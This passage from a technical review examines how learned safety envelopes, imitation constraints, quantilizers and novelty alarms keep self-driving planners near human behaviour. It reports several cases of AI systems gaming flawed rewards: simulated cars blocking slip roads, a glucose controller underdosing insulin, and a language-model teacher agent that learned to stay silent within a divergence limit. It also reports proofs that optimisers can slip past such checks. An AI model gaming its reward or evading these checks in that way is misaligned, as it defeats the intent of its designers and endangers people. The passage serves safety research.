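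Applying an ordinary density check to a longer plan does not give the same guarantee. Kang and colleagues construct a game in which a player starts in the middle of a line and earns a reward for moving right. In the recordings, some players move H steps left and stop. Others move H steps right and then try many different actions, each with a tiny density. A planner that checks H steps ahead moves right because all the actions it checks in that direction are common. After the first step, the recordings contain only further moves to the right, so the planner can't turn back without leaving the data. A Lyapunov density model rejects that first step. Such a game exists for any H, so no plan length always avoids the problem.

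How much the model forbids also depends on the recordings. In another example, the system spirals away from its resting point unless a controller intervenes. With data from random actions, the model allowed only a very small region at a high density limit, but with data from a noisy controller that steadied the system, it allowed most of the region where the data were dense. Human driving is closer to the second case because drivers constantly correct their course, so the model might forbid few ordinary movements.

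### Experiments and the problem of other drivers

Kang and colleagues tested the Lyapunov density model on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, a simulated lunar lander and a simulator of glucose control in diabetes. A planner searched for high reward, using a learned model to predict the effects of its actions, and a constraint kept it close to the training data. Constraining the planner with the Lyapunov density model gave higher rewards in all three tasks than using an ordinary density model, an ensemble's variance or no constraint.

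The researchers could not directly measure when the robot left the distribution, so they counted failures such as falling over. They also reported each method at its best threshold, which a developer would have to find. The robot fell over with a loose threshold, hopped to its target with a moderate one, and stood still with a strict one. Standing still keeps the robot well within the training data but doesn't accomplish the task. A car with too strict a threshold could similarly fail to leave a parking space.

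None of these tasks involves other people, and the theory assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that the current situation and action fully determine the next one. In traffic, the next situation also depends on other drivers. On the slip road, the lorry driver may or may not make room, so f(s, a) is not a single situation and the guarantee no longer applies.

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) averages over possible next situations instead of using a single one. The average can be under the limit even when a rare outcome leaves no acceptable action. Suppose the best next action has a score of 1 if the lorry makes room and 10 if it doesn't, and the lorry makes room 99% of the time. The average is 1.09, well under the limit of 2.30, so the planned action passes the check despite a 1% chance of leaving the car stuck at the end of the slip road. Using the worst case instead would reject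 nearly every action, since another driver could always swerve.

A discount γ below 1 also weakens the guarantee, because densities far in the future count for less. Kang and colleagues use one mainly because it makes the analysis easier. Even if the network learns G perfectly, a density limit of 0.1 with γ = 0.99 guarantees a density of only about 0.002 after 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten steps a second. Errors in the learned density or in G lower this guaranteed density further.

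### Human-like actions in pursuit of a reward

A planner that pursues a reward can drift systematically, not just by accident. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The aim was to shorten everyone's journey, but the cars were rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles. They learned to block the motorway's slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars stuck on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

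A check that assesses each plan separately might pass a planner that stops on a slip road and never moves again, which human drivers hardly ever do. Brief stops there are normal in dense traffic, and a stationary car usually stays still for the next second, so each plan to remain stopped could look like human driving.

The researchers compared two penalties for departing from a base behaviour. In the traffic task, the base behaviour came from a common model of human driving. One penalty applied to differences in the choice of action in each situation, and the other to differences in the occupancy measure, which is how often the planner reaches each situation and takes each action there. The table shows true rewards for versions of both penalties based on the chi-squared divergence, which heavily penalises anything the planner does far more often than the base behaviour. Higher (less negative)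 rewards are better, and traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic control | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base behaviour | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Flawed reward, penalty on choice of action | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Flawed reward, penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

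The glucose task shows how similar actions can lead to very different results. Because the flawed reward counted the cost of insulin, the controller gave slightly less of it at each decision. Its choices stayed close to the base behaviour, but the simulated patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. In the traffic task, which is the closest to driving, the penalty on actions did nearly as well as the one on occupancy. Each result uses the best penalty weight, which the team found by measuring the true reward.

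A runtime check based on this idea would compare stretches of recent driving with human driving, so that a minute spent stationary on a slip road would stand out even if each second looked normal. However, a penalty on occupancy may also suppress useful behaviour. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for penalty weights that would rank a better planner above both a safe but limited one and one that exploited the reward. In two of four small grid-based games, no such weight existed in any of the ten training runs when the penalty was based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. These games are much simpler than driving, but they show that a planner can depart from the base behaviour just as much to improve as to cheat.

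### How a search finds errors in the envelope

Any learned envelope accepts some plans that it should reject. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 candidates, 100 of which are dangerous shortcuts that earn a higher reward than any safe plan. The check rejects 99 of the shortcuts but accepts the other one, along with all 900 safe plans. A planner that chose at random among the accepted plans would take the shortcut about once in 900 choices, but one that chose the plan with the highest reward would take it every time. Testing the check on randomly chosen plans would therefore make it look much safer than it is for a planner that maximises reward.

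In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues examine this problem for planners that must stay close to a learned imitator of a trusted human. They measure closeness by the KL divergence between the planner and the imitator, which replaces the recorded drivers as the reference.

A planner can be close to the imitator but far from the human. Suppose the human never drives through a red light, while the imitator does so with a probability of 1%. The divergence of the human from the imitator is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01, so the imitator looks excellent. A planner that drives through 5% of red lights has a divergence of only 0.04 from the imitator, but its divergence from the human is infinite because it does something the human never does.

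The imitator's 1% need not be a flaw in its training. In a new situation, a careful imitator doesn't have enough evidence to rule out actions that the human would in fact never take. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the human and gives more weight to simpler ones. They prove that, once an event without precedent has occurred, some policy π earns close to the maximum reward while its divergence from this imitator is at most a constant times:

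d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ)

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the reward function, E is the new event and d is a small constant. The last term describes a number computed from the target reward v and the probability ξ that the imitator gave to everything so far. The bound can be small if the event and the reward function are simple to describe.

The proof pairs each hypothesis about the human with a twin that makes the same predictions until E occurs and then predicts that the human will pursue the reward. The twin's program is only slightly longer, so it starts with only slightly less weight. Because E has never happened, both hypotheses fit every recording equally well. If the twins hold a millionth of the total weight, the penalty for switching to the reward-seeking behaviour is log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The planner incurs it only once and can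 then continue with almost no further penalty.

The bound contains no term for how careful the human was or how many recordings there are. More recordings help only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers still find that "unprecedented road conditions occur all the time" despite enormous datasets. A work zone with an unfamiliar layout could be such an event, and a planner rewarded for progress might then drive in a way that no human would.

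The theorem describes a worst case, however. It shows that a harmful policy can exist within the limit, but does not show that training will find it. The idealised imitator also cannot be computed, and real driving networks can be overconfident in new scenes where a careful imitator would be unsure. They might therefore happen to rule out the harmful action, but they might also rule out the correct one.

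Some other measures of closeness, such as total variation distance, are worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If the limit were 5%, a planner could shift up to 5% of its probability to an action that no human ever takes, even if the imitator were perfect. The KL divergence rules this out because it becomes infinite if the planner gives any probability to an action to which the imitator gives zero probability.

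### A language model that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral as the student, and rewarded it according to an automatic rating of how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral also served as the imitator, and they capped the agent's total divergence from it over the conversation at 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

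With a limit of 20, the agent playing the teacher learned to write nothing. The student then also wrote nothing, which was rated neutral and earned half marks. The agent used much of its limit early on to establish the silence, and staying silent after that used very little more. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. With a limit of 10, the agent moved towards silence with moderate success. GPT-3.5, another language model, preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the agent in 89% of comparisons when the limit was 20 and in 85% when it was 10.

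A divergence of 10 corresponds to behaviour that the imitator would produce in about one of every 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that real teachers repeatedly ignore a student in this way even that often. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model trained to imitate them.

Lengthening the conversation under the same total limit left silence about equally frequent in one case and made it more frequent in the other, even though the average divergence per word fell. A small limit per driving plan can therefore be misleading. At ten plans a second, a limit of 0.1 on each plan adds up to the 13.8 in the earlier example within 14 seconds.

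The experiment supports the claim that an agent can use a small divergence to switch an imitator to simple, non-human behaviour, but it does not confirm the whole theory. Silence is simple to describe, but its simplicity does not come from earning a high reward, and the researchers consider current systems too weak to show the exact failure in the theorem. They tested one model in one kind of conversation, and they discarded one of the four runs with a limit of 10 because that agent had learned too little. It is still unknown how strongly the effect would appear in a driving planner.

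### Quantilizers

A planner can limit the damage from such errors by not always taking the best-scoring plan. Jessica Taylor proposed a method called quantilization, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as a model of human driving, by their expected reward. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, choosing each action in proportion to its frequency in the base distribution. With q = 0.1, it imitates the best-scoring 10% of human behaviour.

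If the base distribution gives action a the probability D(a), the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is at most:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

The limit holds because rescaling the top 10% of the distribution to total 100% multiplies each probability in it by ten. An action that one human in a million would take therefore has at most a one in 100,000 chance of being chosen, however high its reward. The same factor limits the expected harm that the reward leaves out. If human driving causes an average of k units of such harm per decision, the quantilizer causes at most k/q on average.

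A planner that picks the plan with the highest sum of reward and likelihood, as the deep imitative model does, has no such limit. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) points out that when actions vary continuously, any single action has zero probability under the base distribution, so always choosing one can be arbitrarily bad. A planner that draws 64 plans from a model of human driving and takes the best has weaker protection, because its chance of choosing any particular plan is at most 64 times the model's.

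Taylor's guarantee suits tasks in which hidden effects can be much worse than expected but not much better. Carey shows that if these effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games whose rewards could be exploited. They did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three, but only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 on a hopping robot, clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee applied in only one of the three games, a pinball game, which was among those two.

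MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and driving is a long series of decisions. If the planner quantilizes each plan separately with q = 0.1, it can make a sequence up to 10 times more likely than in human driving after one plan, 100 times after two and a million times after six. At ten plans a second, a sequence that humans would follow one time in a million could become certain in 0.6 seconds. Quantilizing whole journeys would avoid this, but would require a reliable model of how likely humans are to drive each complete journey.

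Even for a single decision, the limit holds relative to real human behaviour only if the model of that behaviour is accurate. Suppose one driver in a million would drive past the cones into a closed lane, but the model was trained on few recordings of work zones and estimates one in 1,000. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer could do so as often as once in 100 times.

### An imitator that asks for help

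Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the planner close to a more cautious imitator. This imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how the human acts and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. When the hypotheses assign different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

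Suppose three hypotheses predict what a driver will do when an officer signals at a red light:

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.6 |

If the correct hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does, so it gives zero probability to any action the human would never take. A planner then diverges from the human no more than it diverges from the imitator, which fixes the problem with the red lights. The correct hypothesis stays in the set with high probability if the set is large enough, but a larger set leads to more disagreement among the hypotheses and more requests for help.

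The requests become rarer over time, but there can still be many of them. If p_t is the probability of asking at decision t, the sum of p_t³ over all time is finite. A probability of 1/√t would meet this condition and produce about 2,000 requests in the first million decisions, which take roughly 28 hours of driving at ten decisions a second. The car also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer, because at 100 km/h it travels 28 metres every second.

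The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build such an imitator with a practical amount of computation, and Cohen and colleagues could not test theirs. They suggest that an ensemble could approximate the set of hypotheses, much as the worst-case rule in robust imitative planning takes the lowest score from several models. But they are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is strong reason to believe that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities. In the slippery-floor example, the networks agreed with each other, so they would not have asked for help.

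## Setting the alarm threshold

A lower alarm threshold catches more new scenes but also raises more false alarms on familiar ones. When new scenes are very rare, even a detector with a good AUROC may have no threshold that works well.

### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose one scene in 10,000 is truly new. A detector flags 5% of familiar scenes and misses 61% of new ones, as REDOUBT did with nuPlan's rare scenario types. A million scenes then divide as follows:

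| | New scenes | Familiar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 39 | 49,995 |
| No alarm | 61 | 949,905 |

Only about one alarm in 1,280 is correct. Catching every new scene would raise this only to one in 500, because familiar scenes cause nearly all the alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about one familiar scene in 25,600 while still catching the 39 new ones. In practice, a threshold that high would make it miss more new scenes.

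The detector is worth using only if catching one new scene justifies about 1,280 false alarms. That may be true if an alarm makes the car slow down slightly, but it is less likely if an alarm makes the car stop in traffic, since needless stops are dangerous too.

The one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption. If the share were 0.03%, like that of the rare and challenging miles in *WOD-E2E*, about one alarm in 430 would be correct. Computer security has the same problem, because attacks make up a tiny share of network traffic. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits the argument to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson and finds that most machine-learning detectors in that field still have false-alarm rates of around one in 100.

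### From frames to events

A detector that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags 1,800 familiar frames an hour. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the flagged frames come in clusters instead of being scattered as they would be if the checks were independent. If each cluster lasts five seconds, the 1,800 frames form 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds.

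Correlation between frames also makes misses last longer. A detector that misses 61% of new frames would miss ten in a row only 0.7% of the time if the frames were independent, but 61% of the time if it gave all ten the same score.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* therefore counts false-alarm events instead of frames and compares monitors at 0.5, 1 and 2 events per minute. Even the lowest rate means 30 false alarms an hour. The paper notes that its 50 minutes of test driving are too short to measure rates as low as one per hour. To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets that rate, a developer would need about three hours of familiar driving with no false alarms.

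Filtering alarms over time can remove brief ones. *LSRE* (2025), a method for detecting risky situations, flagged 8.29% of frames in 30 minutes of normal simulated driving. A temporal filter reduced this to 0.98%, or about 18 seconds of false alarms. The filter may also delay correct alarms, but this test contained no dangerous events and so could not measure that delay.

### Conformal calibration

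Conformal calibration sets a threshold that limits false alarms without assuming anything about the shape of the score's distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a version for detecting outliers:

1. Set aside n familiar scenes that played no part in training the detector.
2. Compute the novelty score of each one.
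3. Choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, α.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. Raise an alarm when a new scene scores above the threshold.

With 999 calibration scenes and α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th-lowest score. If one more familiar scene is added and the 1,000 scenes are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the added scene is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It raises an alarm only if its score is among the 50 highest, which has a probability of 5%.

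The method does not limit how many new scenes the detector misses. A detector that gave every scene a random score would also meet the 5% limit, but it would catch only 5% of new scenes. The limit also doesn't mean that an alarm is probably correct. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which calibrates a robot's safety check in this way, argues that a score above the threshold reliably indicates OOD data because familiar data rarely score that high. This may hold for a robot that often considers unfamiliar actions, but in the example above only one alarm in 1,280 would be correct.

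To reach a false-alarm rate of α, the method needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration scenes, so a rate of one in 25,600 takes about 25,600 scenes. These scenes cannot be consecutive video frames.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, a threshold calibrated on 1,000 scenes for 10% false alarms typically has a true rate between 8% and 12%. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn that a developer with an "unlucky" calibration set will get too many false alarms on all later data. If a whole fleet shares one threshold, the error affects every car. Bates and colleagues propose a stricter calibration that keeps false alarms within the limit for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as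 95%, though it sometimes detects fewer outliers.

Sharing a calibration set can also raise the false-alarm rate when a developer combines many scores to test whether conditions have changed. An unlucky calibration set shifts all the results in the same direction, but the test assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that a standard test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has a true rate of 20.5% when there are three new scenes for every calibration scene.

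The average false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between conditions. If 10% of driving takes place at night, a detector that flags half of familiar night scenes and no day scenes has an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. Calibrating the threshold separately for day and night solves this if there are enough scenes of each kind.

To deal with correlated frames, a developer can calibrate on whole drives, most simply by taking the highest score from each drive and applying the five steps to those maximums. With α = 5%, at most one familiar drive in 20 then has any false alarms, but the higher threshold will miss more new scenes. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies a more refined version to robots, with a threshold that varies during a task. In that paper, exchangeability holds only approximately when the robot takes on tasks that were not in the calibration data.

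### Limiting misses

A limit on misses requires recorded examples of what the detector should catch. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, studied a simulated aircraft that used a camera to steer along a runway. Its vision network had trained only on clear mornings. The researchers recorded 100 runs in which the weather could worsen, and noted the anomaly score at the moment when the network's position estimate first became too inaccurate. From these scores they calibrated an alarm whose chance of missing such a fault is at most:

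δ + 1/(A + 1) + TV

Here δ is the chosen risk, A is the number of recorded faults, and TV is the total variation distance between the recorded faults and those that occur in use. With 19 recorded faults, the middle term alone is 5%. In 900 test runs with the same mix of weather, the miss rate stayed within the limit at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms even with a limit of 5%.

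The last term is a problem for driving because nobody can measure how much the faults of the next few years will differ from the recorded ones. If TV is 0.5, the alarm may miss more than half of those future faults. The method suits a planned change, such as deploying a system trained in America to Europe after running a trial there.

A limit on misses also depends on what counts as a miss. Farid and colleagues calibrated one version of their detector to miss at most 5% of serious forecasting errors, but it missed a larger share of the cases a person had labelled harmful. The detector that best matched the labels treated roughly the worst 35% of forecast costs as serious, not just the worst 5%.

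### Adding up evidence over time

Several slightly high scores in a row can be better evidence of a change than one very high score. The CUSUM method (short for "cumulative sum") adds up this evidence:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln[g(e_t) / f(e_t)])

In driving, e_t can be the error in a forecast of other road users' movements. These errors have density f in familiar conditions and g after a change. The sum S_t rises when an error is more likely under g than under f, and falls when it is less likely. The sum never falls below zero, so a long familiar stretch can't lower it so far that a later alarm is delayed. The detector raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold b.

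Suppose familiar errors, after rescaling, follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a change shifts the mean to 1. Each error e_t then adds e_t − 0.5 to the sum. In this example, the change comes at step 3 and b is 2.5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Evidence | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
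| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The alarm comes at step 6. A check on single errors with a 5% false-alarm rate would have raised no alarm, because no error exceeded its threshold of 1.64.

Raising the threshold lengthens the delay roughly in proportion, but the time between false alarms grows exponentially. In this example, the sum rises by 0.5 per step on average after the change, so it takes about 10 steps to reach a threshold of 5 and 20 steps to reach 10. If the errors are independent and f is correct, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b steps for a threshold of b. At ten steps a second, that is at least 15 seconds for a threshold of 5 and 37 minutes for a threshold of 10. Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 therefore makes false alarms much rarer, but it leaves the car about one second less to react.

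### Errors that switch between two levels

Guo and Su found that forecasting errors in familiar traffic alternate between a low and a high level, rather than following a single bell curve. The level can change, for example, when a car leaves a quiet road for a busy junction. Between 6% and 42% of errors were at the high level, depending on the dataset and forecasting network. A standard CUSUM detector may wrongly flag a busy junction as a change, or need such a high threshold that it reacts slowly everywhere else.

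The mode-aware CUSUM from 2025 estimates the current error level from the latest error, then compares that error with what is normal at that level. It keeps a separate sum and threshold for each level. A large error caused by a real change could be mistaken for an ordinary error at the high level, which would weaken the evidence of a change.

They tested it with recordings from NGSIM (American motorways), nuScenes and ApolloScape (dense traffic in Beijing). To create changes with a known starting time, they altered the recorded movements in ways designed to cause forecasting errors. The results depended on how much the detector knew about errors after the change:

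| Knowledge of errors after the change | Delay (steps) | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 8.2 | 0.034 | 0.95 |
| Mean and variance | 9.1 | 0.036 | 0.93 |
| Only a minimum size of shift | 12.4 | 0.035 | 0.895 |

The last row is the most realistic, because nobody knows the error distribution of a situation that has not yet occurred. Guo and Su define the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average number of steps to a false alarm, so a rate of 0.035 means one false alarm every 29 steps on average, which is far too often for a car.

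In separate simulations with a much lower false-alarm rate, mode-aware CUSUM reduced the delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps compared with ordinary CUSUM when the level tended to persist, and raised the average time to a false alarm from about 1,200 to 2,200 steps. When the level never changed, the delay fell only from 12.3 to 11.8 steps. The classical guarantees for CUSUM assume a fixed error distribution before the change, and Guo and Su leave the proof for switching levels to a companion paper.

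### A method with guarantees on delay and false alarms

Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, describe a second detector, DC-MMD, which needs no model of errors after the change. It looks at pairs of consecutive errors, so it can also notice when the errors start switching between levels more often than usual. It groups the errors into blocks of m and measures the discrepancy D between the pairs in each block and those in familiar driving. Then it adds up the discrepancies:

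W_k = max(0, W_{k−1} + D_k − ζ)

The offset ζ is there to cancel the small discrepancies that occur by chance. If b is again the alarm threshold, the guarantees are:

- The average delay is at most mb/(√d − √a)² + m√d/(√d − √a), even for the worst starting time.
- The average time to a false alarm is at least m · exp(qb), for some positive constant q.

Here d is the true discrepancy after the change minus the offset ζ, and a measures the noise in each block. The offset has to be smaller than the true discrepancy, which nobody knows in advance. Guo and Su also assume that the errors switch between two levels with fixed probabilities, both before and after the change, and that familiar data give an accurate reference. With their block length of 50, a is at least 0.2. The delay formula then gives no useful limit for discrepancies below about 0.25, which is five times the average for familiar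 blocks.

They set the offset ζ to 0.05, the average discrepancy of familiar blocks, so the terms in the sum average zero on familiar roads. Without a downward drift, the sum can reach the threshold by chance much sooner than an exponential guarantee suggests. A somewhat larger offset would avoid this but delay the detection of small changes.

The experiments used the same three datasets, with recorded positions shifted by half a metre on average. DC-MMD had AUROCs of 0.93 on NGSIM, 0.89 on nuScenes and 0.84 on ApolloScape, compared with 0.88, 0.82 and 0.77 for mode-aware CUSUM. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the altered cases, DC-MMD also flagged 24% to 39% of familiar ones. At the same false-alarm level, its detection delay was 17.5 steps, compared with 26.9 for mode-aware CUSUM. The paper reports that level as a mean time to false alarm of about 2, probably a base-10 logarithm, which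 would mean about 100 steps.

Since the delay of 17.5 steps is shorter than one block of 50, the tested version probably updated a sliding window at every step, while the theorems describe a detector that waits for complete blocks. Both of Guo and Su's methods also have to wait for the forecast period to pass before they can calculate the full error, which takes three seconds for a three-second forecast.

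### The price of caution

A selective-risk curve shows how a planner's failure rate changes as a developer rejects more of its output. A detector ranks all the frames by risk, the developer discards the riskiest first, and the curve plots the failure rate among the frames that remain. If the ranking is random, the curve is flat.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* gives such curves for the planner VAD. The table shows the results of discarding 20% of frames.

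| Ranking | Failure rate among the 80 kept | Failures among the 20 discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.4% | 6.3 |
| Trained on VAD's planning representation | 20.0% | 15.4 |
| Trained on vehicle state, command and plan | 17.1% | 17.7 |
| Perfect | 14.2% | 20 |

The last column shows how many acceptable plans are lost by discarding frames. With the ranking based on vehicle state, command and plan, only about two of the 20 discarded frames contained acceptable plans. Each further batch of discarded frames usually contains more acceptable outputs, because the ranking removes the clearest failures first. For the lane-mapping network LaneSegNet, the failure rate among the remaining frames was 32.9% after discarding 20% of frames and 23.5% after discarding 40%. The second 20% therefore consisted of about 61% failures and 39% acceptable maps.

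These favourable trade-offs depend on failures being common. If only one frame in 10,000 led to a serious failure, and the detector discarded a fifth of all frames, at least 99.95% of the discarded frames would be fine, even with a perfect ranking. A useful curve for a working fleet would have to cover rejection rates far below 1%, and measuring it would take a very large number of recorded failures.

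### New cities and retrained planners

A fixed threshold can become outdated when driving conditions change. Suppose novelty scores in Boston follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of scenes. If narrower streets in the next city raise the average score by 0.5, the same threshold flags about 13%. The scenes there are not exchangeable with the calibration scenes, so the conformal limit no longer applies. The extra alarms are justified only if the planner drives worse in the new city.

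A developer who knows how the mix of scenes has changed can correct the threshold by weighting the calibration scenes. For example, if night driving rises from 10% to 50% of scenes, each night scene gets a weight of 5 and each day scene a weight of 0.56. Weighting can't correct for kinds of scene that are missing from the calibration set.

For slow, unknown changes in the data, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* suggests giving recent data more weight. If weights fall by 1% with each older scene, the calibration set is equivalent to only about 200 equally weighted scenes, however long the recording. That is too few for very low false-alarm rates. More seriously, after enough driving in fog, automatic updating would raise the threshold until fog no longer triggered an alarm, even though the planner would be no better at driving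 in it.

A developer can compare drives over weeks or months to find out whether conditions have changed. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) uses a small network to predict which of two episodes, one new and one older, is newer. If nothing has changed, the network can do no better than chance. A running value starts at 1, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. An alarm is triggered when the value reaches 100, because the chance of it ever doing so is at most 1% if the episodes are exchangeable.

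A network that always guessed correctly would trigger the alarm after 13 episodes. But the value tends to shrink if fewer than about 62% of guesses are correct, so a subtle change may never trigger the alarm. Luo and colleagues intend the method for decisions about later deployments, not for sudden events during a drive.

Retraining the planner can make a threshold obsolete. A detector that uses the planner's latent representation needs its density model refitted as well as its threshold, because the same street now has a different representation. A detector built on a separate foundation model gives the same scores as before, but the planner may now handle scenes it used to fail in, so the old alarms may no longer be useful. Monitoring for changes won't necessarily show whether an update was an improvement. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that its own monitor, which tracks how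 well a model's stated probabilities match the outcomes, can also raise an alarm when the match improves.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends acting only when a change in the data coincides with a measured loss of reliability. A moderate shift may need only recalibration, while a severe one can disrupt the model's ranking of cases and require retraining. Similarly, if a novelty detector still gives new scenes in the next city higher scores than familiar ones, a new threshold is enough. If both groups get the same scores, no threshold can separate them.

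## What the vehicle does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle has a better option than following its plan. In their paper on out-of-distribution data, Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot must always choose an action, even when a check suggests that one of its learned components is unreliable. A moving car still needs steering and braking in the first second after an alarm.

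### Judging the whole system

Sinha and colleagues argue that developers should judge how well the whole system copes with unfamiliar conditions, rather than how well the detector recognises them, because the same error can be harmless in one situation and disastrous in another. A delivery drone that overlooks a distant bird will probably be fine, but it may crash if it overlooks a nearby tree. A system may also tolerate one missed detection but not several in a row. The fallback can itself create a new hazard, for example if a drone with failing vision lands on a busy road. Developers therefore need to design the check, the planner and the fallback together.

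Testing a detector alone can mislead, because its detection rate doesn't show whether the car has time to stop. Suppose detector A catches 90% of dangerous scenes one second before a collision, and detector B catches 70% of them three seconds before. A has the higher detection rate, but a car braking at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h needs 2.3 seconds to stop. The car would stop in time in 70% of the scenes with B and in none with A, because after one second of braking it is still travelling at 28 km/h.

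A system can also reduce alarms by avoiding situations it has little data on, such as a route with roadworks. And it can use alarms to decide which recordings to keep for retraining, since a fleet records far more than it can store. Sinha and colleagues say that saving data only after an incident isn't enough, because whole-system failures are extremely rare even when individual components often make errors.

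However, a result for a whole system holds only for that system. Changing the planner, the brakes or the fallback can invalidate it, and there are far more combinations to test. Sinha and colleagues consider provable safety guarantees practically unattainable without restrictive assumptions about the environment.

The table lists the main responses, roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | Typical trigger | Action | How it can fail |
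|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down or keep more distance | A moderately high novelty score | The vehicle follows the same route with more time and space | It drives slowly into the hazard, or another car hits it from behind |
| Rely more on traffic rules | Little training data near the scene | Rules count for more than imitation in the choice of plan | The rules do not cover the situation |
| Substitute a nearby plan | The plan breaks a fixed rule | The vehicle follows the closest plan that passes | The check misreads the scene in the same way as the planner |
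| Ask a person | Disagreement within an ensemble | The vehicle follows a person's plan or advice | The answer comes too late, or many vehicles ask at once |
| Ask a language model | A scene description unlike earlier ones | The vehicle keeps several escape plans open while the model chooses | The answer is late or wrong |
| Stop | No acceptable plan is left | The vehicle comes to a standstill | It stops in a dangerous place |

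### Slowing down

With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 10 metres from 30 km/h. Slowing down also gives the detector more time to gather evidence. Because slowing down for a false alarm does little harm, the threshold can be lower than for a full stop. Passing an unknown object at a greater distance helps in a similar way.

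Slowing down is not enough if the vehicle should not continue along its path. In spring 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 of its driving systems because the software could allow a vehicle "to slow and then drive into standing water", according to a letter from NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an incident on April 20 in which an unoccupied robotaxi encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Slowing down was a sensible first response, but the vehicle then needed to decide whether to continue at all.

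On a fast road, slowing down also shifts some of the risk to the cars behind. A check against human behaviour may reject the slower plan, as it can reject emergency braking, so the fallback must either be exempt from that check or have a separate one.

### Shifting weight to traffic rules

After an alarm, the vehicle can keep using its learned planner but rely on it less. *RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) combines a planner learned from human driving with one based on traffic rules, and gives the rules more influence as the scene becomes less familiar. It uses no threshold, so the vehicle does not change abruptly from one planner to the other.

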